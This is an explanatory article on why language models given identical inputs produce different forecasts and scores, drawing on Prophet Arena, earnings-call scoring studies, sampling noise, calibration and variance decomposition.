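# Why language models given the same facts make different forecasts

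## What does it mean to give several models the same facts and ask for one number?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People also use them to forecast. A user describes a situation and asks how likely an event is, or what a price will be on some date, and the model returns a number, usually with a few paragraphs of explanation, called a rationale. The number is a point forecast, a single figure that can be a probability (62%) or a quantity (a price, a growth rate). Two models given the same question often return numbers that are far apart, each with a rationale that reads well on its own. Researchers have been trying to find out why, mostly in experiments from 2025 and 2026.

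On 12 October 2026, the financial news site Finbold asked four chatbots what the cryptocurrency XRP, then trading at about $1.39 and down 24% since January, would be worth on 31 December. The forecasts were $1.45 from Anthropic's Claude, $1.55 from Google's Gemini, $1.80 from OpenAI's ChatGPT and $2.40 from the Chinese model DeepSeek, so the predicted gains ranged from 4% to 73% over eleven weeks. The rationales also differed. Claude's included tight policy at the US Federal Reserve, delays to a crypto bill called the CLARITY Act and a software flaw in XRP's ledger that developers had since patched. Gemini's focused on volatility and heavy derivatives trading, ChatGPT's on institutional demand and exchange-traded funds, and DeepSeek's on large holders buying more.

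Each of these considerations is a driver, meaning a fact in the input that bears on the outcome. Finbold's exercise can't show whether DeepSeek's forecast was the highest because DeepSeek gave more weight to the large buyers, since the four systems may have worked from different evidence. Chatbots can search the web, and each may have found its own sources. Claude's answer included Bitcoin's failure to hold a range of $86,000 to $90,000, while ChatGPT's included Bitcoin's fall below $83,000 that same day. Finbold also apparently asked each system only once, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT would have answered $1.80 again an hour later. The full prompts and settings are unknown too.

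Similar exercises from earlier in the year show how little can be learned from a single answer. In February, when XRP also stood near $1.40, 24/7 Wall St.'s *We Asked 4 AI Models What XRP Will Be Worth* (2026) reported answers from $1.40 to $14 for the same year-end date. In July, according to BTC-ECHO's *ChatGPT traut XRP 30 Prozent zu* (2026), ChatGPT forecast $1.40 when the price was about $1.10. That forecast and the October figure of $1.80 both imply a gain of nearly 30%. With one answer per occasion, we can't tell whether ChatGPT tends to add a standard mark-up to the current price or the match is a coincidence. Its February range of $3 to $4 doesn't fit the pattern, since it was two to three times the price at the time. By 1 December, when Daodu (2026) took up the coin again in *ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini Neon Vote on Whether XRP Is a Buy*, it had apparently slipped under $1, below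 all four October forecasts, but one price on one date is almost no evidence of which model forecasts better.

### Where the differences can enter

To find out why models' forecasts differ, researchers use an identical-input test, in which every model gets the same text, question and instructions and cannot search for more information. The forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena works this way. Such a test rules out differences in the information or instructions the models receive, but leaves other possible causes.

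| Source of variation | What differs | Does an identical-input test remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved material | The pages, prices and dates that each system finds for itself | Yes |
| Training knowledge | What each model absorbed in training, and up to what date | No |
| Weights | How far the answer moves when one driver changes and everything else stays fixed | No |
| Prompt | The instructions, the role and the answer format | Partly: the wording is the same, but models can react to it differently |
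| Presentation | The order, framing and layout of the facts | Partly, for the same reason |
| Sampling noise | Chance differences between repeated answers by one model to one unchanged prompt | No, but repeated runs measure it |

Most people who ask why two models disagree have the weights in mind, but the table shows why the effect of the weights is hard to isolate. Even when both models receive the same input, a gap between their forecasts may come from weights, training knowledge, chance or a reaction to the wording. The rationales alone cannot show the cause, because it takes a separate test to check whether a rationale describes what actually produced the answer (its faithfulness).

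### The same prompt is not the same information

Models that receive the same two-page briefing have already processed a large part of the written record, and no two developers use quite the same record for training. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model, after which its training data supposedly stops, and experimenters often rely on that date to make sure that no model has seen the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that these dates are closer to a guideline than a guarantee. The researchers asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year, and it had no record of one. When they added an instruction that put its cutoff in November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this could have been a good guess,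 since newspapers in October had discussed a November visit.

Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. It is a particular danger in backtesting, which poses questions about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. Search engines can leak information even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, limiting results to the months before the announcement, and got a page dated January that mentioned the prize. If the outcome gets into a shared briefing, every model can copy it, so the models should seem to agree more than they would on an open question. If it is in some models' training data but not others', memory should create a gap between their forecasts that an experimenter could easily mistake for a difference in judgement.

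More subtly, a model may have learned other people's forecasts in training. Since May 2023, the prediction site Manifold has had a market on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, with traders explaining their bets in public. A model that has learned from those pages starts with the crowd's probability, and Paleka and colleagues point out that even models with similar cutoff dates may differ in how much of this information they have.

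The best defence against leaked outcomes is to ask about events that have not happened yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) does this for the model leaderboard in its FutureEval benchmark, giving the major models live questions with one standardised prompt. This keeps the answers out of every model's training data, but it does not equalise the models' background knowledge.

### How a model produces a number

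A language model writes its forecast the same way it writes everything else, one token (a word or a fragment of a word or number) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the model writes out its reasoning before the figure, every earlier word influences the figure, so two runs that differ in the first paragraph can end at different numbers.

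A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. At higher temperatures it draws at random, favoring more probable tokens. Suppose a model is about to write a percentage, and its probabilities are 40% for "30", 35% for "60" and 25% for "65". At temperature zero it will answer 30 every time. If the software instead draws in proportion to those probabilities, the answers will average about 49. The repeated 30 looks like a firm forecast, even though most of the probability is on 60 and 65.

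Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns against temperature zero because it hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. In a long chain of reasoning, it can also lock in early word choices that are not typical of where the model would usually end up. It does not guarantee repeatable results either. Messing cites measurements in which the computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary between runs at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

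The spread of a model's answers over repeated runs is different from the spread of possible outcomes, and a point forecast shows neither. Suppose a cryptocurrency has a 40% chance of ending the year at $1.10, a 35% chance of $1.50 and a 25% chance of $3.00. The most likely price is $1.10, the median is $1.50 and the mean is about $1.72. Three models could agree on all of those chances and still report three different prices, because "what will it be worth?" does not specify which summary the user wants. DeepSeek's rationale in the XRP case included a path down to $1 or lower, which a reader could not infer from the $2.40 forecast. For a yes/no question, by contrast, one probability describes the whole range of outcomes.

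### Scoring forecasts and splitting up their spread

The usual measure of accuracy for yes/no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose model A gives 60% and 80% to two events, model B gives 80% and 60%, and both events happen. A's score is (0.4² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.10, and B's is (0.2² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.10. A leaderboard of average scores would show no difference between the two models, even though their forecasts are 20 percentage points apart on both questions.

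Brier scores also depend on the questions. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate will average 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time, despite having no more skill on the second set.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a model gives 70% to ten events and seven happen, it is well calibrated at that level. A well-calibrated forecast can still be rather useless, as an example from Paleka and colleagues shows. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave and one will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred is elected. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% candidates won, but her forecast is plainly more useful. It also has a better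 Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the flat forecast.

Neither measure says where disagreement comes from. For that, researchers use a variance decomposition, a calculation that splits the spread of answers into shares due to the item (here, the question), the model, the prompt and chance. They put every question to every model under several wordings, repeat each combination, and treat each answer as an overall average plus a series of adjustments. If the adjustments are independent of one another, their variances add up:

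Var(answer) = V(item) + V(model) + V(prompt) + V(item × model) + V(item × prompt) + V(model × prompt) + V(noise)

The item term is large when some events are more likely than others. The model term is large when one model consistently gives higher forecasts than another. The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. Suppose model A answers 60% and 20% on two questions and model B answers 40% on both. Each averages 40%, so the model term is zero, and their 20-point disagreement on each question is entirely in the item × model term. Differences in weights should largely affect that term, because two models that weigh a driver differently will disagree most on the questions where that driver is prominent.

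Messing applied a fuller version of this calculation to tasks other than forecasting, and the shares varied widely. When three models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, the choice of judge and its interactions with item and prompt accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, and the main effect of prompt wording for less than 0.5%. When models took a multiple-choice knowledge test, the questions accounted for about 80%. The shares therefore depend on the task and the models tested. They also describe the variance of an average score. Chance variation between runs contributed under 0.5% to the average safety score, but only because averaging over many calls cancels it out. Messing found it large for single items, and someone who asks one chatbot one question once has no averaging to reduce it.

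### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Wide disagreement among language models is harder to dismiss now that the best systems no longer forecast badly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot. On 5 September, however, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

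The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, put several systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the systems are being compared with a fixed set of old forecasts. The Institute lists the same caveat and plans to collect a new round of human forecasts. Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench's prediction-market questions, where forecasters receive the current market price, and found that none of the 527 entrants had reliably beaten that price by August.

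Most of the top results come from specialised systems that search for evidence and often combine several models. Cassi AI's entry, the highest-ranked AI system on ForecastBench in July, pools the forecasts of an ensemble and uses another model to analyse their reasoning before producing a final number. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind these specialised systems.

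## How far apart are the forecasts when the inputs are the same?

The Prophet Arena benchmark takes its questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people buy and sell contracts on future events. A contract pays $1 if the stated outcome happens, so a price of 74 cents implies a probability of about 74%. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark to compare 23 models and model variants on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. Sports made up 76% of the events, entertainment 8%, politics 7% and other subjects 9%. One event can contain many yes/no questions, which the researchers call markets, such as one for each team in "Who will win the NBA championship?"

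For each event, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for about ten recent sources and summarised each in a few sentences. Yang and colleagues combined the summaries with the current Kalshi prices and sent the same briefing to every model, with an instruction to give higher-ranked sources more weight. Each model returned a probability for every market and a three-sentence rationale. The researchers excluded forecasts made in the last three hours before an event resolved, because by then access to live news matters more than reasoning.

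The overall accuracy scores come from all 1,367 events. The results on removing news or prices, how closely models followed the market, rewording the prompt and reasoning quality come from a random subset of 100 events. The appendix on how far apart the models' forecasts were doesn't specify which events it covers.

A football match between Real Madrid and the Saudi club Al Hilal in June 2025 is a typical case. Kalshi's prices implied about a 74% chance of a Madrid win, 15% of a draw and 14% of an Al Hilal win. GPT-4o's forecast was 70%, 20% and 10%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 79%, 13% and 8%. The briefing covered Madrid's line-up problems under a new coach and an injury to Al Hilal's top scorer. In GPT-4o's rationale, the line-up problems were a reason to raise the chance of a draw, while in Gemini's they were minor compared with the injury. If the rationales are accurate, the two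 models weighted the same factors differently. Nobody tested this by changing one factor and holding the rest fixed.

### What a distance of 0.43 means

To measure disagreement across many events, Yang and colleagues used the L2 distance. It treats each model's probabilities for an event as a list and combines the gaps between two lists into one number:

distance = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₘ − qₘ)²]

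Here p is one model's probabilities, q is the other's, and m is the number of markets in the event. In the football match the gaps were 9, 7 and 2 percentage points, so the distance was √(0.09² + 0.07² + 0.02²), or about 0.12, which is larger than any of the three gaps.

The distance between Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, two models that Meta released as one family, averaged 0.43 across events. Only one other pair was further apart. This distance would mean a 43-point gap only if every event had a single market. When two models differ by the same amount on each of an event's m markets, the distance is that amount multiplied by √m, so the gap needed to reach 0.43 shrinks as the number of markets grows.

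| Markets in the event | Gap on every market that gives a distance of 0.43 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43 points |
| 2 | 30 points |
| 4 | 22 points |
| 10 | 14 points |
| 50 | 6 points |

The full set contains 72,136 markets, an average of about 53 per event, though a few very large events could be raising that average considerably. The appendix contains no mention of adjusting for the number of markets. The average of 0.43 could therefore come from gaps of about 30 percentage points in two-team games, gaps of about 6 points in questions with 50 possible answers, or a mix of the two.

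Comparing one pair of models with another is safer if both pairs answered the same events. The GPT-5 variants, which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning, gave similar forecasts. The two Llama models gave forecasts that were further apart, even though they were almost equally accurate (Brier scores of 0.208 for Maverick and 0.219 for Scout).

The distances alone can't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that models "reason about events in fundamentally different ways". They also include sampling noise, and the appendix gives no distance between two runs of the same model for comparison. The models also differed in what they knew before reading the briefing. The researchers tested their memory with 100 Kalshi events that closed before October 2023, within every model's training period. In economics and politics, GPT-5 was right about every event it claimed to remember.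 Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognise events in every category, but almost all of the outcomes they recalled in politics and in climate and weather were wrong. How much these false memories affect forecasts of new events is still unknown.

Sports make up a large share of the events, which is another reason not to generalise from the distances between models. Yang and colleagues found that the accuracy ranking of their five main models stayed the same when sports were reduced to a quarter of the events, but they don't report whether the distances did too.

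### The pull of the market price

Every briefing included the market price, which was already a good forecast. Across the full set, the price had a Brier score of 0.187, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.184. Most models stayed close to the price despite a warning in the prompt against relying on market data alone.

Where the models' forecasts differed from the market's, they were usually more cautious. Yang and colleagues plotted the models' probabilities against the market's for outcomes that did happen, and the models' were lower in a large majority of events. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 followed the market most closely. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above the market when the price was around 50% to 60%, but rarely gave very high probabilities. Llama 4 Scout was the most cautious, even when the market price implied near certainty. The comparison leaves out outcomes that did not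 happen, so it can't show whether the models also avoided probabilities near zero or simply gave lower probabilities overall. The warning in the prompt may also have caused some of the caution.

The researchers then removed parts of the briefing. Average accuracy was highest with both news and prices and lowest with neither. It was almost as high with prices alone as with both, but the models' accuracy scores were more spread out without the news. This is a spread in accuracy, not in the forecasts themselves. News helped more in politics than in sports or entertainment.

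A shared market price probably brings the models' forecasts closer together. In the football match, both models put Madrid's chances within five points of the market price, even though they adjusted it in opposite directions. Without the price, they might have been much further apart. Yang and colleagues don't report how far apart the forecasts were in the runs without prices, so the size of the effect is unknown. But when there is no market, as with next year's sales at a private company, models will probably disagree more than they did in Prophet Arena.

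Shared news can have the opposite effect if the sources conflict. In the briefing for a question about Bitcoin's price on 4 July 2025, one summary had Bitcoin trading at $107,024 and another had it testing resistance at $70,000. Predictions for July ranged from about $97,000 to $131,000. Two models could read all of this and disagree because they relied on different sources. Yang and colleagues compared this question with an almost identical one from five days later. Adding the sources improved accuracy on one question and worsened it on the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which one improved.

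### Wording, coherence and the quality of the reasoning

Small changes in the prompt's wording had little effect. Five models answered the 100-event subset with the original prompt and with three rewrites: a shorter one, a longer one and one that Grok 4 wrote. No model's Brier score moved by more than about 0.01, and GPT-5's stayed between 0.159 and 0.165. Averaging a model's forecasts over all four prompts barely improved accuracy, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the forecasts already being so similar. All four prompts asked for the same thing in the same format, so the result doesn't show how instructions that change the task would affect forecasts.

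Changing how the model expressed its forecast mattered far more. The researchers asked each model ten times for a yes or no instead of a probability, and used the share of yes answers as the forecast. Brier scores got worse by 0.05 to 0.07 for all five models. Too little of this loss can be explained by the coarse scale, which Yang and colleagues blame because ten answers can only give multiples of 10%. Suppose a model says yes in proportion to the probability p that it would otherwise state. Random variation across ten answers then adds p(1 − p)/10, which is at most 0.025, to its expected Brier score. The rest of the loss must come from models whose share of yes answers did not match their stated probabilities. A model that puts an event at 70% may well say yes all ten times, so how often it repeats an answer is a poor guide to how likely the event is.

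Incoherence does not explain the disagreement either. Yang and colleagues checked whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to 100%, within a small tolerance, and whether any model rated a stricter condition as more likely than a looser one. For example, Bitcoin can't be more likely to finish above $220,000 than above $200,000. Every model scored at least 0.993 out of 1 on the first check and 0.90 on the second. The models gave all their probabilities for an event in a single answer, which makes consistency easier than across separate conversations. Coherent forecasts can still be poor. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score for mutually exclusive outcomes (0.996) and the worst Brier score of all the models (0.303).

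The clearest differences between models were in the written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 graded rationales from 1 to 5 on several criteria. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both averaged 3.66 for extracting relevant evidence. For reasoning synthesis, meaning how well a rationale combines and weighs its evidence, GPT-5 averaged 4.14, Gemini 3.19 and Llama 4 Scout 2.29. For the fit between the reasoning and the final probability, the same three models averaged 3.97, 3.67 and 2.37. Human raters who graded 170 rationales came within one point of Claude's grades more than 94% of the time. This is weaker support for those grades than it sounds, because the models' average scores all lay between about 2 and 4.

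Yang and colleagues argue that some models forecast better than others mainly because of synthesis and fit. GPT-5's results are hard to reconcile with this. With minimal reasoning effort, its synthesis score fell from 4.14 to 3.26, close to Gemini's, but its Brier score rose only from 0.184 to 0.188. The grading rules may explain this. A rationale earned the top mark for synthesis only if it gave explicit numerical weights, and the top mark for fit only if every probability was "mathematically derivable" from the evidence. The scores therefore measure how fully a rationale spells out a calculation, not whether that calculation produced the forecast. When Yang and colleagues asked 12 models and variants for more structured reasoning, the Brier score of each changed by less than 0.02.

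### How much of the spread is chance

None of these results separates lasting differences between models from sampling noise. The best evidence on that noise comes from tasks that closely resemble forecasting.

In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officer of a particular public company on a particular date and to rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They wanted to predict the real executive's survey answer, not how the economy would perform. The study covers 6,075 survey responses from 2002 to 2025, and the researchers ran the prompt three times for each one.

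A single answer was fairly stable on this task. Differences between repeated calls made up about 4% of the variance in the scores, and differences between survey observations made up the other 96%. The standard deviation of the three answers to one prompt averaged 2.2 points. After averaging the three calls, only 1.5% of the variance was due to chance. GPT-5.4 could also search the web, so repeated calls may not have used the same material.

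But the 96% depends on how much the observations differ from one another, as well as on the noise:

share between observations = V(observations) / [V(observations) + V(noise)]

Suppose repeated answers have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the observations have a standard deviation of 16 points, differences between them account for 256/265, or 97%, of the total variance. If the observations have a standard deviation of only 4 points, that share drops to 16/25, or 64%, with the same noise.

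Graham and colleagues' data varied a lot between observations. It covered 24 years, including the 2008 financial crisis, and when an executive had answered the survey before, the prompt included up to 12 of the earlier answers, which GPT-5.4 was told to treat as a strong guide. For executives with no earlier answers, the model's scores within a given quarter were only about 25% as spread out as the real executives' scores. Chance probably made up a larger share of the variance in the model's scores for this group, although the researchers don't report a separate figure. Because the repeated calls all went to one model, they can't show how chance compares with the differences between models.

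Collodel (2026), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, found much more noise in a different kind of output. Gemini 2.5 Flash read transcripts of 293 European Central Bank press conferences and, for each one, simulated 30 traders with different attitudes to risk, biases and styles of analysis. Each trader forecast three-month, two-year and ten-year interest rates. The spread of the 30 forecasts had a correlation of about 0.5 with how much market rates moved the next day.

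Collodel ran the unchanged prompt ten times for each conference and calculated a reliability score, which is the share of variance that comes from real differences between conferences and not from noise:

reliability of R runs = V(conferences) / [V(conferences) + V(noise)/R]

A single run had a reliability between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the maturity, and the average of ten runs reached about 0.75. By this formula, 0.75 for ten runs corresponds to about 0.23 for one, so more than three-quarters of the variance in a single run was due to chance. The 0.75 is slightly too high because Collodel estimated the differences between conferences from ten-run averages, which still contain a tenth of a single run's noise variance. Subtracting that noise would lower the ten-run figure to about 0.67.

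Collodel tested 15 rewordings of the prompt on 30 conferences and found reliability between 0.55 and 0.66. In a separate check of three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small ChatGPT model and Claude Sonnet 4.5), it was between 0.41 and 0.50. The lower figures for the models may not mean that the choice of model matters more than the wording, because Collodel ran each prompt and each model only once per conference, so both sets of figures also include sampling noise. The prompt figures are even higher than those for single runs of the unchanged prompt, which is hard to explain if rewording can only add variation. The most likely explanation is that the 30 conferences in the prompt check differed more from one another than the full set did.

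The average of the three models' results tracked market movements better than any one model's did. Collodel takes this as a sign that the models pick up different useful information, arguing that averaging would not help if they differed only by measurement error. The models may well pick up different information, but averaging would also help if they differed only by chance, because independent errors partly cancel out. Collodel relies on the same effect when averaging ten runs of Gemini.

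These figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be combined into a general estimate of how noisy AI forecasts are. Graham and colleagues measured the noise in one model's optimism scores, as a share of the variation among 6,075 survey responses over 24 years. Collodel measured the noise in how much 30 simulated traders disagreed, and that disagreement can change a lot from run to run even when their average forecast hardly moves. Neither figure can be subtracted from Prophet Arena's distances, which compare lists of probabilities for real events.

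Directly measuring how much of the difference between models is due to chance would require running every model at least twice on the same forecasting questions. Suppose two runs of Llama 4 Maverick were typically 0.30 apart, and so were two runs of Llama 4 Scout. The distance between the two models is 0.43. Squared distances add like variances, so chance would account for about 0.30²/0.43², or roughly half, of the squared distance between them. If repeated runs were 0.05 apart, chance would account for about 1%.

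## Do models agree when they only have to score a text, not predict?

A model that forecasts from a briefing has to judge what the text says about the present situation, such as how serious an injury is or how worried a company's managers sound, and then estimate what will follow. Models can disagree at either stage, and their forecasts don't show which. Researchers can study the first stage alone by giving several models the same text, asking each to rate some quality of it on a numerical scale, and comparing the ratings. The models don't have to predict anything, and in principle the text contains everything they need.

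In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score earnings calls, in which company executives discuss their latest results and take questions from financial analysts. The models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored the executives' answers from 1,946 calls that companies in the S&P 500 stock index held in 2024. The answers averaged about 3,900 words per call. Each model scored every call on thirteen measures, including sentiment, uncertainty about the company's future, the clarity of the answers, climate risk, political risk and several aspects of corporate culture, such as innovation and integrity.

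The researchers gave every model the same definition and scale for each measure and told it to use only the text. They set the temperature to zero and gave the models no tools. Each response contained a score, a confidence level and a short justification.

### How closely the scores agreed

The researchers compared the models in pairs, using rank correlation. A value of 1 means two models put the calls in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The average over all pairs and measures was 0.52. Sentiment had the highest average, at 0.85, and a measure that required counting had the lowest, at 0.23.

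The models also differed in how high their scores were. For a typical measure, the standard deviation of the seven scores for a single call was about three-quarters that of all scores across all calls.

A variance decomposition, here into shares for the transcript, the model and a remainder, shows what kind of disagreement this was.

| Measure | Mean rank correlation | Transcript share | Model share | Remainder |
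|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Innovation | 0.76 | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 21% | 62% | 17% |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Political risk (five models) | 0.52 | 48% | 5% | 47% |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 13% | 59% | 28% |
| Specificity ratio (the counting task) | 0.23 | 4% | 68% | 28% |
| Average of all thirteen | 0.52 | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% |

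The transcript share is the part on which the models agree, because they all score certain calls higher than others. The model share reflects some models scoring consistently higher than others. The remainder covers cases where a model scores a particular call higher or lower than expected from the model's usual scores and the call's scores across models.

The models ranked the calls by uncertainty in a fairly similar order but used different parts of the scale, so subtracting each model's average from its scores would remove about four-fifths of the disagreement. For political risk, the same correction would remove less than a tenth, because nearly all of the disagreement was about particular calls. Steady differences in level don't affect rank correlations, so the average correlation can be 0.52 even though the transcript accounts for only a third of the variance. Without the model share,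 the transcript would account for 34.4/(34.4 + 32.2), or 52%, of the remaining variance.

Each measure had only one prompt, so the model share also includes the effect of that prompt's wording on each model's scores. If a phrase in the integrity prompt leads one model to score every call higher, the calculation counts this as a difference between models.

Averaging the seven models' scores makes the ranking of the calls more reliable than the level of the scores. Boustanifar and Mansouri calculated both:

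reliability of the ranking = transcript / (transcript + remainder/7)

reliability of the level = transcript / (transcript + model/7 + remainder/7)

For integrity, the first formula gives 0.76 and the second 0.51. Ten of the thirteen measures reached the researchers' benchmark of 0.80 for ranking, but only five did for level. Forecasts are levels, so someone deciding whether to insure against a flood needs to know if the risk is 5% or 30%. Knowing only that it is higher than a neighbour's risk doesn't help much.

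Models can rank texts in nearly the same order and still give different marks on average. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models marked short written answers on a scale from 0 to 4. When each model's marks were averaged over three runs, the correlations between models were about 0.9, far above the average correlation for earnings calls. But the GPT model's average mark was 2.16, while Qianwen's was 1.99.

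### How much of the remainder is noise

Each model scored each call only once per measure, so the remainder combines consistent differences in how a model scores a particular call with random variation between runs. If Llama gives a call an unusually high score for integrity, it might do so in every run, or the score might be high only this time. Separating the two would require repeated runs.

A model's scores can vary between runs even at temperature zero. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports 97% consistency across three runs at that setting, slightly below the 98% at 0.5.

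Random variation between runs probably explains only a small part of the disagreement between models on sentiment. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran financial texts, including earnings calls, through three OpenAI models 50 times. For sentiment, consistency was above 0.94 on kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect. One of the three models, GPT-4o mini, was also the OpenAI model in the earnings-call study. However, sorting texts into categories is easier to repeat than scoring them on a fine scale, and scores for integrity or clarity may be noisier than those for sentiment. When the models had to predict future earnings, the weaker ones gave noticeably different figures from run to run.

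Smith, Ho and Laux (2026), in *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, compared disagreement within and between models. Five models labelled song lyrics in three rounds for traits such as whether the narrator had high or low self-esteem or sought recognition. If the models differed only by chance, two models should agree about as well as two runs of one model. They agreed less well on self-esteem, where kappa was between 0.72 and 0.83 within models but only about 0.61 between them. For seeking recognition, kappa was 0.47 to 0.68 within models and 0.42 between them, so chance could account for much more of the disagreement. The comparison is rough because the number of songs with three usable labels ranged from about 1,500 for one model to 56,000 for another.

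Leaked outcomes could also have affected some models' scores, for example if a model had learned in training how a company's shares reacted to a call. Boustanifar and Mansouri found little sign of this. Across the 21 pairs of models, the gap between training cutoffs was not correlated with how well the two models agreed. OpenAI's and Mistral's models share a cutoff of October 2023, and their average correlation was 0.62. The average was also 0.62 when each was paired with Google's model, whose cutoff is fifteen months later.

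### The Best Buy call

On a call in November 2024, executives at Best Buy, an American electronics retailer, discussed how import tariffs might affect their business. GPT-4o mini gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its justification quoted their remarks that "tariffs are very complex" and "higher prices are not helpful". Alibaba's Qwen gave the same call 0.00. Its justification also mentioned tariffs, alongside supply chains and promotions, but concluded that the discussion showed no significant political risk. The other models' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.70.

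Boustanifar and Mansouri attribute this gap to different implicit definitions of political risk. The prompt makes that explanation doubtful, because it lists tariffs as an example of political risk and instructs the model to answer exactly 0.00 if the text contains no explicit reference to such risks. Qwen's justification mentioned tariffs, so its zero looks more like a failure to apply the prompt's definition than the use of a different one.

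Qwen and Anthropic's Claude both gave 0.00 to more than 99% of the calls, while the other five models scored 12% to 42% of them as having some political risk. Qwen's score for Best Buy is therefore weak evidence of how it read the company's remarks. The study used a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. A larger version might have followed the instruction.

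The researchers left Qwen and Claude out of their political-risk statistics because the two models' scores almost never changed and so could not distinguish one call from another. The correlation of 0.52 for political risk therefore covers only the other five models and leaves out the most extreme disagreement on that measure.

Still, Qwen probably didn't miss the passage, since its justification mentions the tariffs. The gap apparently arose from how the models turned that fact into a number. This assumes that their justifications reflect how they reached their scores.

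### When the models had to count

The specificity ratio had an average correlation of only 0.23 between models, although it should have been the easiest measure to agree on. It is the number of specific items in a text (names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations) divided by the number of words. The prompt spelled out the rules for counting items, down to treating "Apple Inc." as one.

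Both numbers in the fraction, the count of specific items and the total word count, were unreliable. The median number of specific items ranged from 12 for GPT-4o mini to 100 for Gemini. The models agreed somewhat better on which calls contained more of them, with a correlation of 0.43. The word counts were much worse, with a correlation between models of only 0.12. Some models stated a total, and for others the researchers calculated it from the ratio. DeepSeek's and Qwen's totals were about a tenth of the true number, while GPT-4o mini's were more than twice the true number. DeepSeek's responses described dividing the number of characters by 4.5 to get the total.

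Errors of this size outweigh any difference in judgement. Suppose two models both find 50 specific items in a 3,900-word text, so the true ratio is about 0.013 items per word. If one model estimates the length at 390 words and the other at 7,800, their ratios will be 0.128 and 0.006, a twentyfold difference.

When Boustanifar and Mansouri replaced the invented totals with the true word counts, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.47, still below the 0.54 for a looser version of the task in which the models rated how specific the text was overall. The models agreed less under the exact rule because it required a calculation they couldn't do reliably.

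The same thing can happen in forecasting if a briefing leaves arithmetic to the model, such as working out annual growth from quarterly sales. Two models may then give different forecasts even though they give growth the same weight.

### Confidence and justifications

The models' confidence did not help identify the calls on which they disagreed. About 30% of confidence levels were exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95. When both models in a pair were at or above their own median confidence, the average correlation between their scores was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for all calls. With the strictest confidence cut-off, it fell to 0.33.

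This doesn't necessarily mean that confident models disagree more. On climate and political risk, the models were most confident when they found no risk. Selecting the confident answers therefore leaves calls with nearly identical scores, and correlations tend to be low when scores vary little. The strictest cut-off also left only six of the thirteen measures. A better test is to compare a model's confidence with its score's distance from the consensus. The correlation was −0.08, so confidence was almost useless as a guide to how closely a model agreed with the others.

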